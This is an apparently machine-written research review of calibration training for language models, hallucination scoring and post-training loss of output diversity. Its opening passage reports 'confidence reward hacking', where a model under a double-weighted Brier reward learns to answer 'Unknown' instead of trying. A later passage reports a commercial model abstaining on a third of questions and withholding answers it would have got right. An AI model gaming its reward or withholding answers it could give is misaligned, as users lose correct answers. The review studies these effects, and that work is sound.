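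If the Brier part of the reward counts double, a calibrated model with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so giving up then earns a higher reward than trying. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions about supplied documents, after removing two sources at random. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21% with a reward for correctness alone, 20% with RLCR's reward, and 10% with the double weight. On the easiest questions, it was 63%, 63% and 53%. Late in training, some of the responses under rewards of this kind were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

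Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking", which is a little harsh, since many users would be happy with a model that declines to answer when it is more likely wrong than right. But on a set of difficult mathematics problems, the double weight reduced accuracy to zero at every level of difficulty. The model trained for correctness had solved 53% of the easiest group, so it would have got at least some of those problems right more often than not.

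A reward that avoids this incentive can still lower accuracy in practice. Most of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved to be sound kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training, but one, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rewards, cut accuracy on the easiest mathematics problems from 53% to 33%.

### One confidence before reasoning and one after

Finlay and colleagues compared several such rewards under the same training set-up and added their own method, CALIBER, which has the model state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. If the model solves a problem in five of eight training attempts, the target for the first confidence is 5/8 on every attempt, because before reasoning the model can only estimate how well it does on problems like this. The target for the second is 1 on the successful attempts and 0 on the others. Each confidence earns a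 Brier-type reward, and correct answers earn 1 point, as in RLCR.

The main results below use the second confidence for CALIBER. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, and SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. None of the models were trained on either.

| Model and test | Measure | Correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | ECE | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
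| 7B, mathematics | AUROC | 0.502 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
| 7B, mathematics | Accuracy | 78.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| 7B, GPQA | ECE | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | ECE | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| 30B, mathematics | ECE | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 30B, GPQA | ECE | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| 30B, GPQA | Accuracy | 59.9% | 42.8% | 58.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding confidence at all, and the choice of method matters less. On the mathematics problems, calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. Those figures are somewhat too favorable because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to pick each method's best checkpoint, though they did no further selection for the other tests. With the larger model, RLCR lost 17 points of accuracy on GPQA, which shows that a method can greatly reduce accuracy on other tests even if it barely does so on the kind of problems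 used in training.

SimpleQA is the hardest test, because the 7-billion-parameter model got only about 5% of the questions right. CALIBER greatly reduced the model's ECE, but the resulting 0.296 is still poor for a model that is nearly always wrong. Training on problems with checkable numerical answers evidently improves calibration on other subjects but doesn't fully fix it.

Some low ECEs in the comparison are also nearly meaningless. A method that asks for confidence only before reasoning gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, but an AUROC of only 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. The model had learned roughly what share of problems it solves and stated about that share as its confidence every time.

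### Repairing a finished model

The rewards above require a developer to change the reinforcement learning. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instead start from a model that has already gone through preference training. They attribute its overconfidence to what they call preference collapse, in which preference training gives the favourite answer a higher probability than the share of people who prefer it. They argue that this effect carries over to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions.

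The calibration-aware fine-tuning of Xiao and colleagues is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter as the target. This minimises cross-entropy, which, according to the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, should produce calibration on questions like those in the training data. This seems to conflict with an experiment in which He and colleagues made a model overconfident by training it on answer letters. The difference is probably that He and colleagues took their training questions from one easy, unrelated task, while the mixed set of Xiao and colleagues includes many questions that the model gets wrong. Cross-entropy heavily penalises certainty about a wrong letter.

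The table gives the ECE for the letter each model chose. The first three columns of figures cover held-out questions from the same sources as the training data, and the last three cover ARC-Challenge, which has science questions from a different source.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | ARC: temperature scaling | ARC: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
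| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning beat temperature scaling on familiar questions for all four models, but on ARC-Challenge only for Olmo and Mistral. Xiao and colleagues also report a second ECE that includes all the answer options, as OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 did. By that measure, temperature scaling was better on the familiar questions for every model. Fine-tuning clearly works, but its advantage over temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, is less certain.

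The repair doesn't seem to undo the preference training. When GPT-4 compared answers from before and after the repair, it chose the repaired version's answers 46% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy on the familiar questions rose by one to four percentage points.

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when such a repair can be made without losing accuracy. Each kind of model has a maximum accuracy at which an ECE of zero is still possible, and a model above that threshold must lose some accuracy to become perfectly calibrated. They don't know how to find the threshold for a real model, so developers can't yet use the theory to predict whether a repair will reduce accuracy. Their experiments support the lesson of the Brier reward, since a model they trained only to reduce its ECE ended up guessing at random, with 25% accuracy and almost perfect calibration.

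All these tests used multiple-choice questions and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The repair has not yet been extended to free-form answers, which make up most of what an assistant writes.

### OpenAI's argument about guessing

OpenAI's researchers returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at the company. The paper reprints the GPT-4 plots but is mainly about hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training, even though developers want to get rid of them, because the usual tests reward guessing.

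Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

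They propose to deduct points for errors and to tell the model so in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). With t at 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that answers with a chance p of being right then earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.9 answering earns 0.6 points, and at p = 0.6 it loses 0.6, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which must be a slip. A penalty of 2 would make it worth guessing at anything above 67%.)

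This proposal is closer to the Brier reward than it looks. Suppose a model sits the test at every threshold from 0 to 1, and answers wherever t is below its confidence c. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the results, with any positive weights that keep the total finite, gives a reward that favours both accuracy and honest confidence. If the weight at each threshold is 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns

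∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and an error costs

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = c²

which is exactly the reward in RLCR. A developer could therefore use the same idea to test models and to train them.

A journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and added an experiment with four commercial models on SimpleQA. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, but it also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who judged the change by accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the technique raised the score at every penalty they tried, including zero.

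When the penalty was zero, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers instead. That result therefore comes from a different technique, which unsurprisingly did not lower accuracy.

The argument is weaker when it moves from public benchmarks to what companies do. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise these scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, and the OpenAI authors were in a position to know, but they present no records of such decisions. One of their own examples shows that developers can resist the pressure to raise scores. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, and OpenAI released it even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

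The proposal had not changed the main benchmarks by the time the *Nature* version appeared. That version still found that most popular benchmarks favour guessing, though it cites a recent "net score" that deducts 1 point for each error, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This is a step towards the proposal, but it uses a single fixed threshold that isn't stated in the question.

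### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

Both versions of the paper show that a calibrated base model has to produce falsehoods, which seems to make calibration the problem rather than its loss. Kalai and Vempala had earlier proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from the training data.

The standard example is a person's birthday that the training text never mentioned. When a base model has to complete a sentence giving that date, the best it can do is assign each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each date is right 1/365 of the time. But the model writes by sampling from them, so 364 out of 365 samples will be false. It could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but such sentences rarely continue that way in real text, so the model would no longer match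 the frequencies it learned from.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this to

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often one errs when using the model's probabilities to separate valid statements from randomly chosen false ones in an even mix. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and for birthdays their ratio is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it rates as likely and the share of real text that falls among them. If a fact is impossible to learn, sorting is no better than chance, so twice the misclassification rate is close to 1. The error rate must then also be close to 1 unless δ is large.

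Facts that appear only once in the training data are nearly as bad. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that doesn't hallucinate therefore can't be calibrated in this sense, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that assistants "should be poorly calibrated".

This is correct for δ, but the GPT-4 plots don't show δ, which compares the text a model writes with the text it learned from. A model that replies "I don't know" about every obscure birthday has a large δ, but can still be right about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. This match between confidence and accuracy is what matters to users, and the theorem gives no reason to sacrifice it.

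The theorem doesn't justify GPT-4's multiple-choice results either. For questions with exactly one correct option and no way to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the bound without δ, so worse calibration doesn't loosen the bound on errors in the setting where OpenAI measured it. GPT-4 did become more truthful about common misconceptions during the same post-training. Fewer falsehoods and worse calibration can therefore occur together, but none of these results show that the gain in truthfulness required the loss of calibration.

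The researchers use "calibration" in both senses. According to the summary of Vempala's talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treating "I don't know" as an error destroys calibration and encourages confident guessing, which makes the loss of calibration a harm to repair. His remedy is what the 2025 paper calls behavioural calibration, which means that for any stated threshold, the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. Testers can check this by varying the threshold and counting errors, without seeing token probabilities or asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, also relies on abstention, explaining that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

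### What developers measure instead

The SimpleQA experiment in *Nature* shows how companies' models behave by default. It reports each model's accuracy and its score when 1 point is deducted for each error. Accuracy minus that score is the share of questions the model answered wrongly. The model abstained on the questions it answered neither correctly nor wrongly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
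|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Kalai and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, since they used default settings and did no tuning, but the gap in abstention between Claude and the other three is too large to be a rounding error. When the question included an instruction to guess, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding some answers it would have got right. This tendency to abstain presumably comes from post-training, and it lowers Claude's accuracy on a widely used test. We can't tell from the figures whether Anthropic trained for it deliberately, or whether it was related to calibration.

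A model can also abstain often without abstaining at the right moments. In two further runs, abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which sets the same thresholds as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero on the equivalent penalty scale, worse than if they had answered nothing. Commercial models of late 2025, including the cautious one, were therefore still markedly overconfident when the stakes were high and the rules were explicit.

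OpenAI reached the first level of uptake, acknowledgement, by publishing the GPT-4 plots. Its researchers reprinted them in 2025, which suggests that the company had published no newer ones. If so, it is hard to argue that OpenAI reached the second level, routine measurement. Anthropic acknowledged the effect as early as 2022, in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues.

OpenAI still measures hallucination. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a section on it that relies on errors flagged by users. This measure is useful and arguably closer to what customers complain about, but it counts false statements and doesn't test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model could hallucinate half as often and still be just as overconfident in its remaining errors. Hallucination testing is therefore related to measuring calibration, but is at most a partial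 response to the finding about calibration.

Evidence for the third level, training against the effect, comes mostly from research. CALIBER is the nearest case, because Cohere researchers trained the company's models with a published reward for accurate confidence. But they were comparing methods, and they don't describe the result as part of the recipe for a released product. The Olmo 3 recipe includes no reward for accurate confidence. OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse an error is. Without that number, developers have no threshold to enforce in training or in release tests. None of these documents makes calibration a condition for releasing a model, which would be the fourth level.

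## Lost diversity: what was measured and what causes it

The concentration of probability that makes a model overconfident can also make it repetitive. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95, someone who asks the same question 100 times will get that answer about 95 times, even when several others are just as good. This is a serious problem for someone who wants ten ideas for a story, or who lets a model attempt a hard problem 16 times in the hope that one attempt succeeds, though it hardly matters to someone who asks for the capital of France.

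### Measuring variety

Output diversity can mean variety among answers to one prompt or variety across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured both in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) by having models write 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 answers and averaged the 500 scores. For across-input diversity, they took the first answer to each prompt and scored those 500 answers together. A model that summarises a given article the same way every time has no per-input diversity, but its across-input diversity can still be normal because different articles need different summaries. A model that gives every story the same ending loses across-input diversity too.

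The score also depends on what counts as a difference. "Take the bus, it's cheapest" and "Public transport will cost you least" share no words but give the same advice. Kirk and colleagues used three measures:

- For lexical variety, they counted the different runs of one to five words in a set of answers, with a correction for length.
- For semantic variety, they used Sentence-BERT, a network that turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers, so identical answers score 0.
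- For logical variety, a classifier judged whether sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, added the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different answers a set contains. One puts the similarities between all n answers into a table, divides it by n, and computes its eigenvalues λ:

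Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ · log λᵢ)

A set of sixteen answers scores 1 if they are all identical and 16 if they are all unrelated. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.2, so the second adds little to the score.

None of these measures can fully replace a human reader. Kirk and colleagues cite a study because it found that such measures match human judgements of diversity well, while Karouzos and colleagues cite the same study because it found that the measures still do worse than people.

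### The 2022 post and its correction

A Conjecture researcher who writes as janus posted an early description of the problem, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, on the forum LessWrong in 2022. It compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it replied in almost the same words each time that there is no one answer, often giving a single next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The bias remained when the prompt said the number came from a fair die.

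Raising the temperature didn't restore diversity. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it departed from the stock reply. A higher temperature had corrected Anthropic's multiple-choice probabilities, but in longer text every token is another chance for an error. janus also edited answers halfway through and let the model continue. It usually adapted to the edit for about a sentence, then returned to almost the same ending.

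The title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally ended in "due to RLHF". janus later added a correction at the top of the post after learning from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The observations still held, but the title's explanation for them was wrong. Before the correction, janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and nobody had objected.

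A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the post that announced the correction, summarised OpenAI's newly published description of its models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, had gone through RLHF. But RLHF could still have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly, through the model answers it was trained on. Jan Leike of OpenAI told another commenter that these came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models, but he didn't specify whether any of those models had gone through RLHF.

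A second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which had actually been trained with RLHF. The model did not show the same preference for 97, and the base model's answers were not consistently the most varied across four prompts for random numbers. The test was small and covered only the next token. A commenter who had written poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 far narrower than text-davinci-002, and suggested that the test might miss this because a model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in finished outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

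### A controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues avoided the confusion about training methods by training the models themselves. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and ran PPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) towards the fine-tuned model. The third method, "best-of-16", used the same reward model without reinforcement learning. For each post, they generated 16 summaries with the fine-tuned model and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

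GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries higher than the fine-tuned model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which the RLHF model hadn't trained on. But its summaries of any one post were much less varied, on both the lexical and semantic measures. Variety across summaries of different posts fell much less, but Kirk and colleagues regard this drop as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more alike. Logical variety didn't differ meaningfully between the models.

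The best-of-16 summaries varied across posts at least as much as the fine-tuned model's on the lexical and semantic measures. The reward model's scoring therefore can't explain the whole drop in diversity, and reinforcement learning must have narrowed the output further. The result also held for OPT, another family of base models, at several sizes.

The evidence for lost diversity comes from summarisation alone, though the abstract presents the loss as a general effect of RLHF. In early tests on general instructions, the team found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect their measures work poorly on long answers, which is plausible but leaves open whether RLHF makes those answers less diverse. They also used the supervised fine-tuned model as the baseline and didn't measure the base model's diversity, so their results don't show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had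 already removed.

### Finished assistants

Models that people use show a similar lack of variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), which reports that aligned models of many families and sizes give very similar outputs. They also cite West and Potts (2025), whose finding is in their title, *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*. The comparison with base models matters because training on similar text could also make assistants similar.

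The same review also covers work on effects on users. People who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that were less distinct in meaning, and writing with a language model reduced the diversity of what people wrote. Individuals can't easily notice these effects, because someone who gets a good idea from a model has no way of knowing that thousands of others got the same one.

### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

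The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts this narrowing. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply it to raters who disagree. Suppose a share p of them prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits their judgements exactly scores A higher by log(p/(1 − p)). RLHF divides that gap by β and takes the exponential, so the best policy's odds are

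π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds among raters are 1.5 to 1. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the policy's odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who prefer B see their answer in about one reply out of 60. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy gives A when the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

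| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to style. They write that even if raters hardly care which of two synonyms a text uses, the best policy would still choose one of them nearly all the time. The table shows that this happens only when β is very small. At a β of 0.1, a 51% to 49% preference leads the policy to choose the preferred synonym only 60% of the time.

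Amplifying the majority's preference can benefit users. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer and 40% misread the question, users are better off with a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues concede this. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the preference data they trained on, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. But the formula doesn't distinguish careless raters from raters with different values.

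Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the collapse, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward. The two accounts agree once the penalty is split into its parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

H(π), the entropy, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, so this part of the penalty encourages variety. H(π, π₀), the cross-entropy, is large when the policy writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. One weight, β, controls both, and the complaint is that developers can't encourage variety more strongly without also holding the policy closer to the reference. A developer who wants the policy to match the 60/40 split among raters would need a β of 1, which would also penalize departures from the reference ten times as much as a β of 0.1.

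GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a more general proof. For any two answers, the normalising constant cancels and leaves

log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The last term causes the amplification shown in the table. It is zero when both answers earn the same reward, as they often do when a program checks them, so equally correct answers keep the relative odds they had before training. Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra 90 times for every time it draws a diagram, and both solutions are correct. After ideal training, algebra is still 90 times as likely, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. Once training has removed the wrong answers, almost all of the model's solutions use algebra.

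GX-Chen and colleagues show that in reinforcement learning, either direction of the KL term can specify a collapsed policy. Researchers often blame such collapse on the usual "reverse" form, which they expect to favour a single peak, whereas they expect the "forward" form, which swaps the two distributions, to cover all of them. In the version presented at a 2026 conference, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is the result of training working correctly, not a fault of the algorithm. The paper's title is slightly broader than the proof, because collapse follows under common settings, such as a small β or a reference model that already strongly favours one good answer, but a large β and small reward gaps would leave the best policy varied.

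### Testing the theory

The formula describes the outcome of perfect training, so its predictions need checking against real runs. The simplest prediction is that a heavier KL penalty should preserve more variety. Kirk and colleagues tested this by repeating their summarisation runs with different values of β. A higher β made the summaries worse, as expected, but it also made the summaries of each post less varied, a result the researchers do not explain.

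*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, an October 2026 study by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, supports the theory. They trained models on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

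The trained side came to dominate the models' answers under all three methods, even when the base model had leaned the other way. With supervised fine-tuning, this happened within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The models also favoured the trained side on topics left out of training and when answering in their own words. In the RLHF and DPO runs, more training or a weaker KL penalty strengthened the effect.

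The two studies may have reached different results about the penalty because they ran the optimisation differently. Kirk and colleagues used PPO, which estimates the reward and the penalty from sampled text. Dierking and colleagues permitted only two answers, so they could compute the reward and the penalty exactly, and their training should follow the formula much more closely.

A narrow default would matter less if users could get the other view by asking for it, so Dierking and colleagues told the models which principle to follow. As training went on, the models increasingly gave the answer from the side they were trained toward, regardless of the instruction. Most of the time, they could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the requested principle. Briefly training them on only that identification task restored much of their ability to follow the instruction and left the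 default mostly unchanged.

The experiment isolates a mechanism. Dierking and colleagues stress that it doesn't describe deployed assistants, whose training combines many goals. It is also a severe test, because every training example in the standard runs favoured the same side, so a model that always picked that side had learned exactly the preference in the data.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most complete evidence on where in training variety disappears comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who used the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 that the Allen Institute released. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, story writing and contested questions of value. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

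Besides the base model, there were three versions each of Think, which reasons before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly, one from each stage of training (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning). The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

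| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.3 million worked answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, whose diversity had already fallen by 62%. Instruct regained some of that diversity while training on 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources, including several GPT models, so it appears to have lost less at this stage. DPO then removed 23 points of what Instruct had regained, but only 4 points from Think, which had little left to lose.

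Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data shapes when variety disappears. The numbers fit that conclusion, but Think and Instruct differ in more than their data. Instruct had an extra round of fine-tuning, and retraining a collapsed model on almost any new data may restore some variety. The similar end points, 38% and 34%, are also less striking because the two models share a training history.

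Post-training made answers less varied in meaning, while their wording stayed as varied or became more so. Averaged over the tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 different answers out of 16 to about 1.8, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it ended at 1.3. On story prompts, Think's semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a lexical measure alone would suggest that post-training increased diversity. The base model's low lexical score probably reflects repetitive text, since Conjecture's second post describes davinci falling into loops of three or four sentences.

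Reasoning before answering doesn't explain the Think models' loss of diversity either. When Karouzos and colleagues made these models answer without reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, but the answers became no more varied on nearly all tasks. Variety increased slightly for story writing and for instructions with strict format rules.

### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones?

Some loss of variety is an improvement, as when a model that used to give eight different wrong answers to a sum now always gives the right one. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers by comparing how far semantic variety fell among all 16 answers and among the correct ones only. In a hypothetical case where variety falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones, half of the drop is real narrowing and half comes from the disappearance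 of errors.

The real share was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, and between 57% and 64% on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it was 38% (MBPP) and less than 10% (HumanEval). The programming figures may be too low, because a measure built for ordinary prose can miss differences in how programs work. When the team compared the structure of correct programs instead, Think's solutions looked more alike than the base model's, although the scores quoted for the two models come from different problem sets.

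Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of repeated attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solves 56% of the problems in a single attempt and Think solves 93%. Taking the most common of 16 answers (voting) raises the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question tests for.

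Stories have no correct answers, so they can't be split the same way. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare stories in pairs, and it chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Over the same training, semantic variety fell by 63%, and the number of meaningfully different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero models' stories kept nearly all the variety but were chosen in only about half of their comparisons.

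The 97% win rate is weak evidence that the stories are good, because a base model that never learned to follow instructions is easy to beat. Some of the base model's variety may also have come from stories that became incoherent. Still, the result shows how a developer could miss the loss of diversity. The judge sees one story from each model and can't tell that the winner has written nearly the same story many times. A reward model can't detect this repetition either, because it scores each answer separately.

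### Whether RLHF is the cause

RLHF can reduce the variety of a model's outputs, as Kirk and colleagues showed by applying it to a fine-tuned model, but variety can also fall without it. text-davinci-002 lost much of its variety without RLHF. Olmo 3 Think and Instruct lost about two thirds of their semantic variety, although no version of Olmo 3 went through RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022.

It would be just as hasty to blame supervised fine-tuning and rule out reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 learned to imitate answers from models that had themselves been post-trained, including DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If those answers already lacked diversity, a model that imitated them faithfully would lack it too. The loss would then appear during supervised fine-tuning, though part of it may have come from the earlier models' reinforcement learning. The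 same uncertainty applies to text-davinci-002, which was trained on highly rated samples.

RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they also solved about as many GSM8K problems as the base model did (50% to 61%, against 56%). Training that hardly changes what a model can do may well leave its variety alone, so this result is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. Where reinforcement learning had a stronger effect, it could reduce variety much more. On GSM8K, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning, the largest loss at any single stage other than supervised fine-tuning.

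Karouzos and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning without a KL penalty as a partial remedy, because Think regained 4 points that way. In theory, dropping the penalty should produce the most complete collapse. Think probably improved because a penalty would have kept it close to a reference model that had already collapsed, while a short run without one let it move away before the reward could narrow it again. Instruct, which entered the same stage with more variety, lost 5 points.

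Separating the causes would require fine-tuning one copy of a base model on human-written answers and another on answers from other assistants, then applying the same reinforcement learning to both. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the training data to future work.

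## Lost diversity: the remedies and where developers used them

Although the causes haven't been separated, researchers have proposed ways to protect or recover variety by changing which answers a model trains on, what the training rewards, or how users phrase their requests. Most of these remedies reduce quality somewhat, and several gains are smaller than the headline figures suggest. Developers have shown little sign of adopting the remedies. Reasoning training is a partial exception, because a loss of variety there can stop the training from working.

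### Training on rare good answers

To build pairs for DPO, developers often have a reward model score many answers to a prompt, then train on the highest-scoring against the lowest-scoring. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, all at Meta, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only how the pair is chosen. The method, DivPO, uses a margin ρ, a percentage of the gap between the best and worst scores. Answers within ρ of the top count as good, and answers within ρ of the bottom count as bad. DivPO then pairs the rarest good answer with the most common bad one. The simplest measure of rarity is the probability the model itself gives to the answer.

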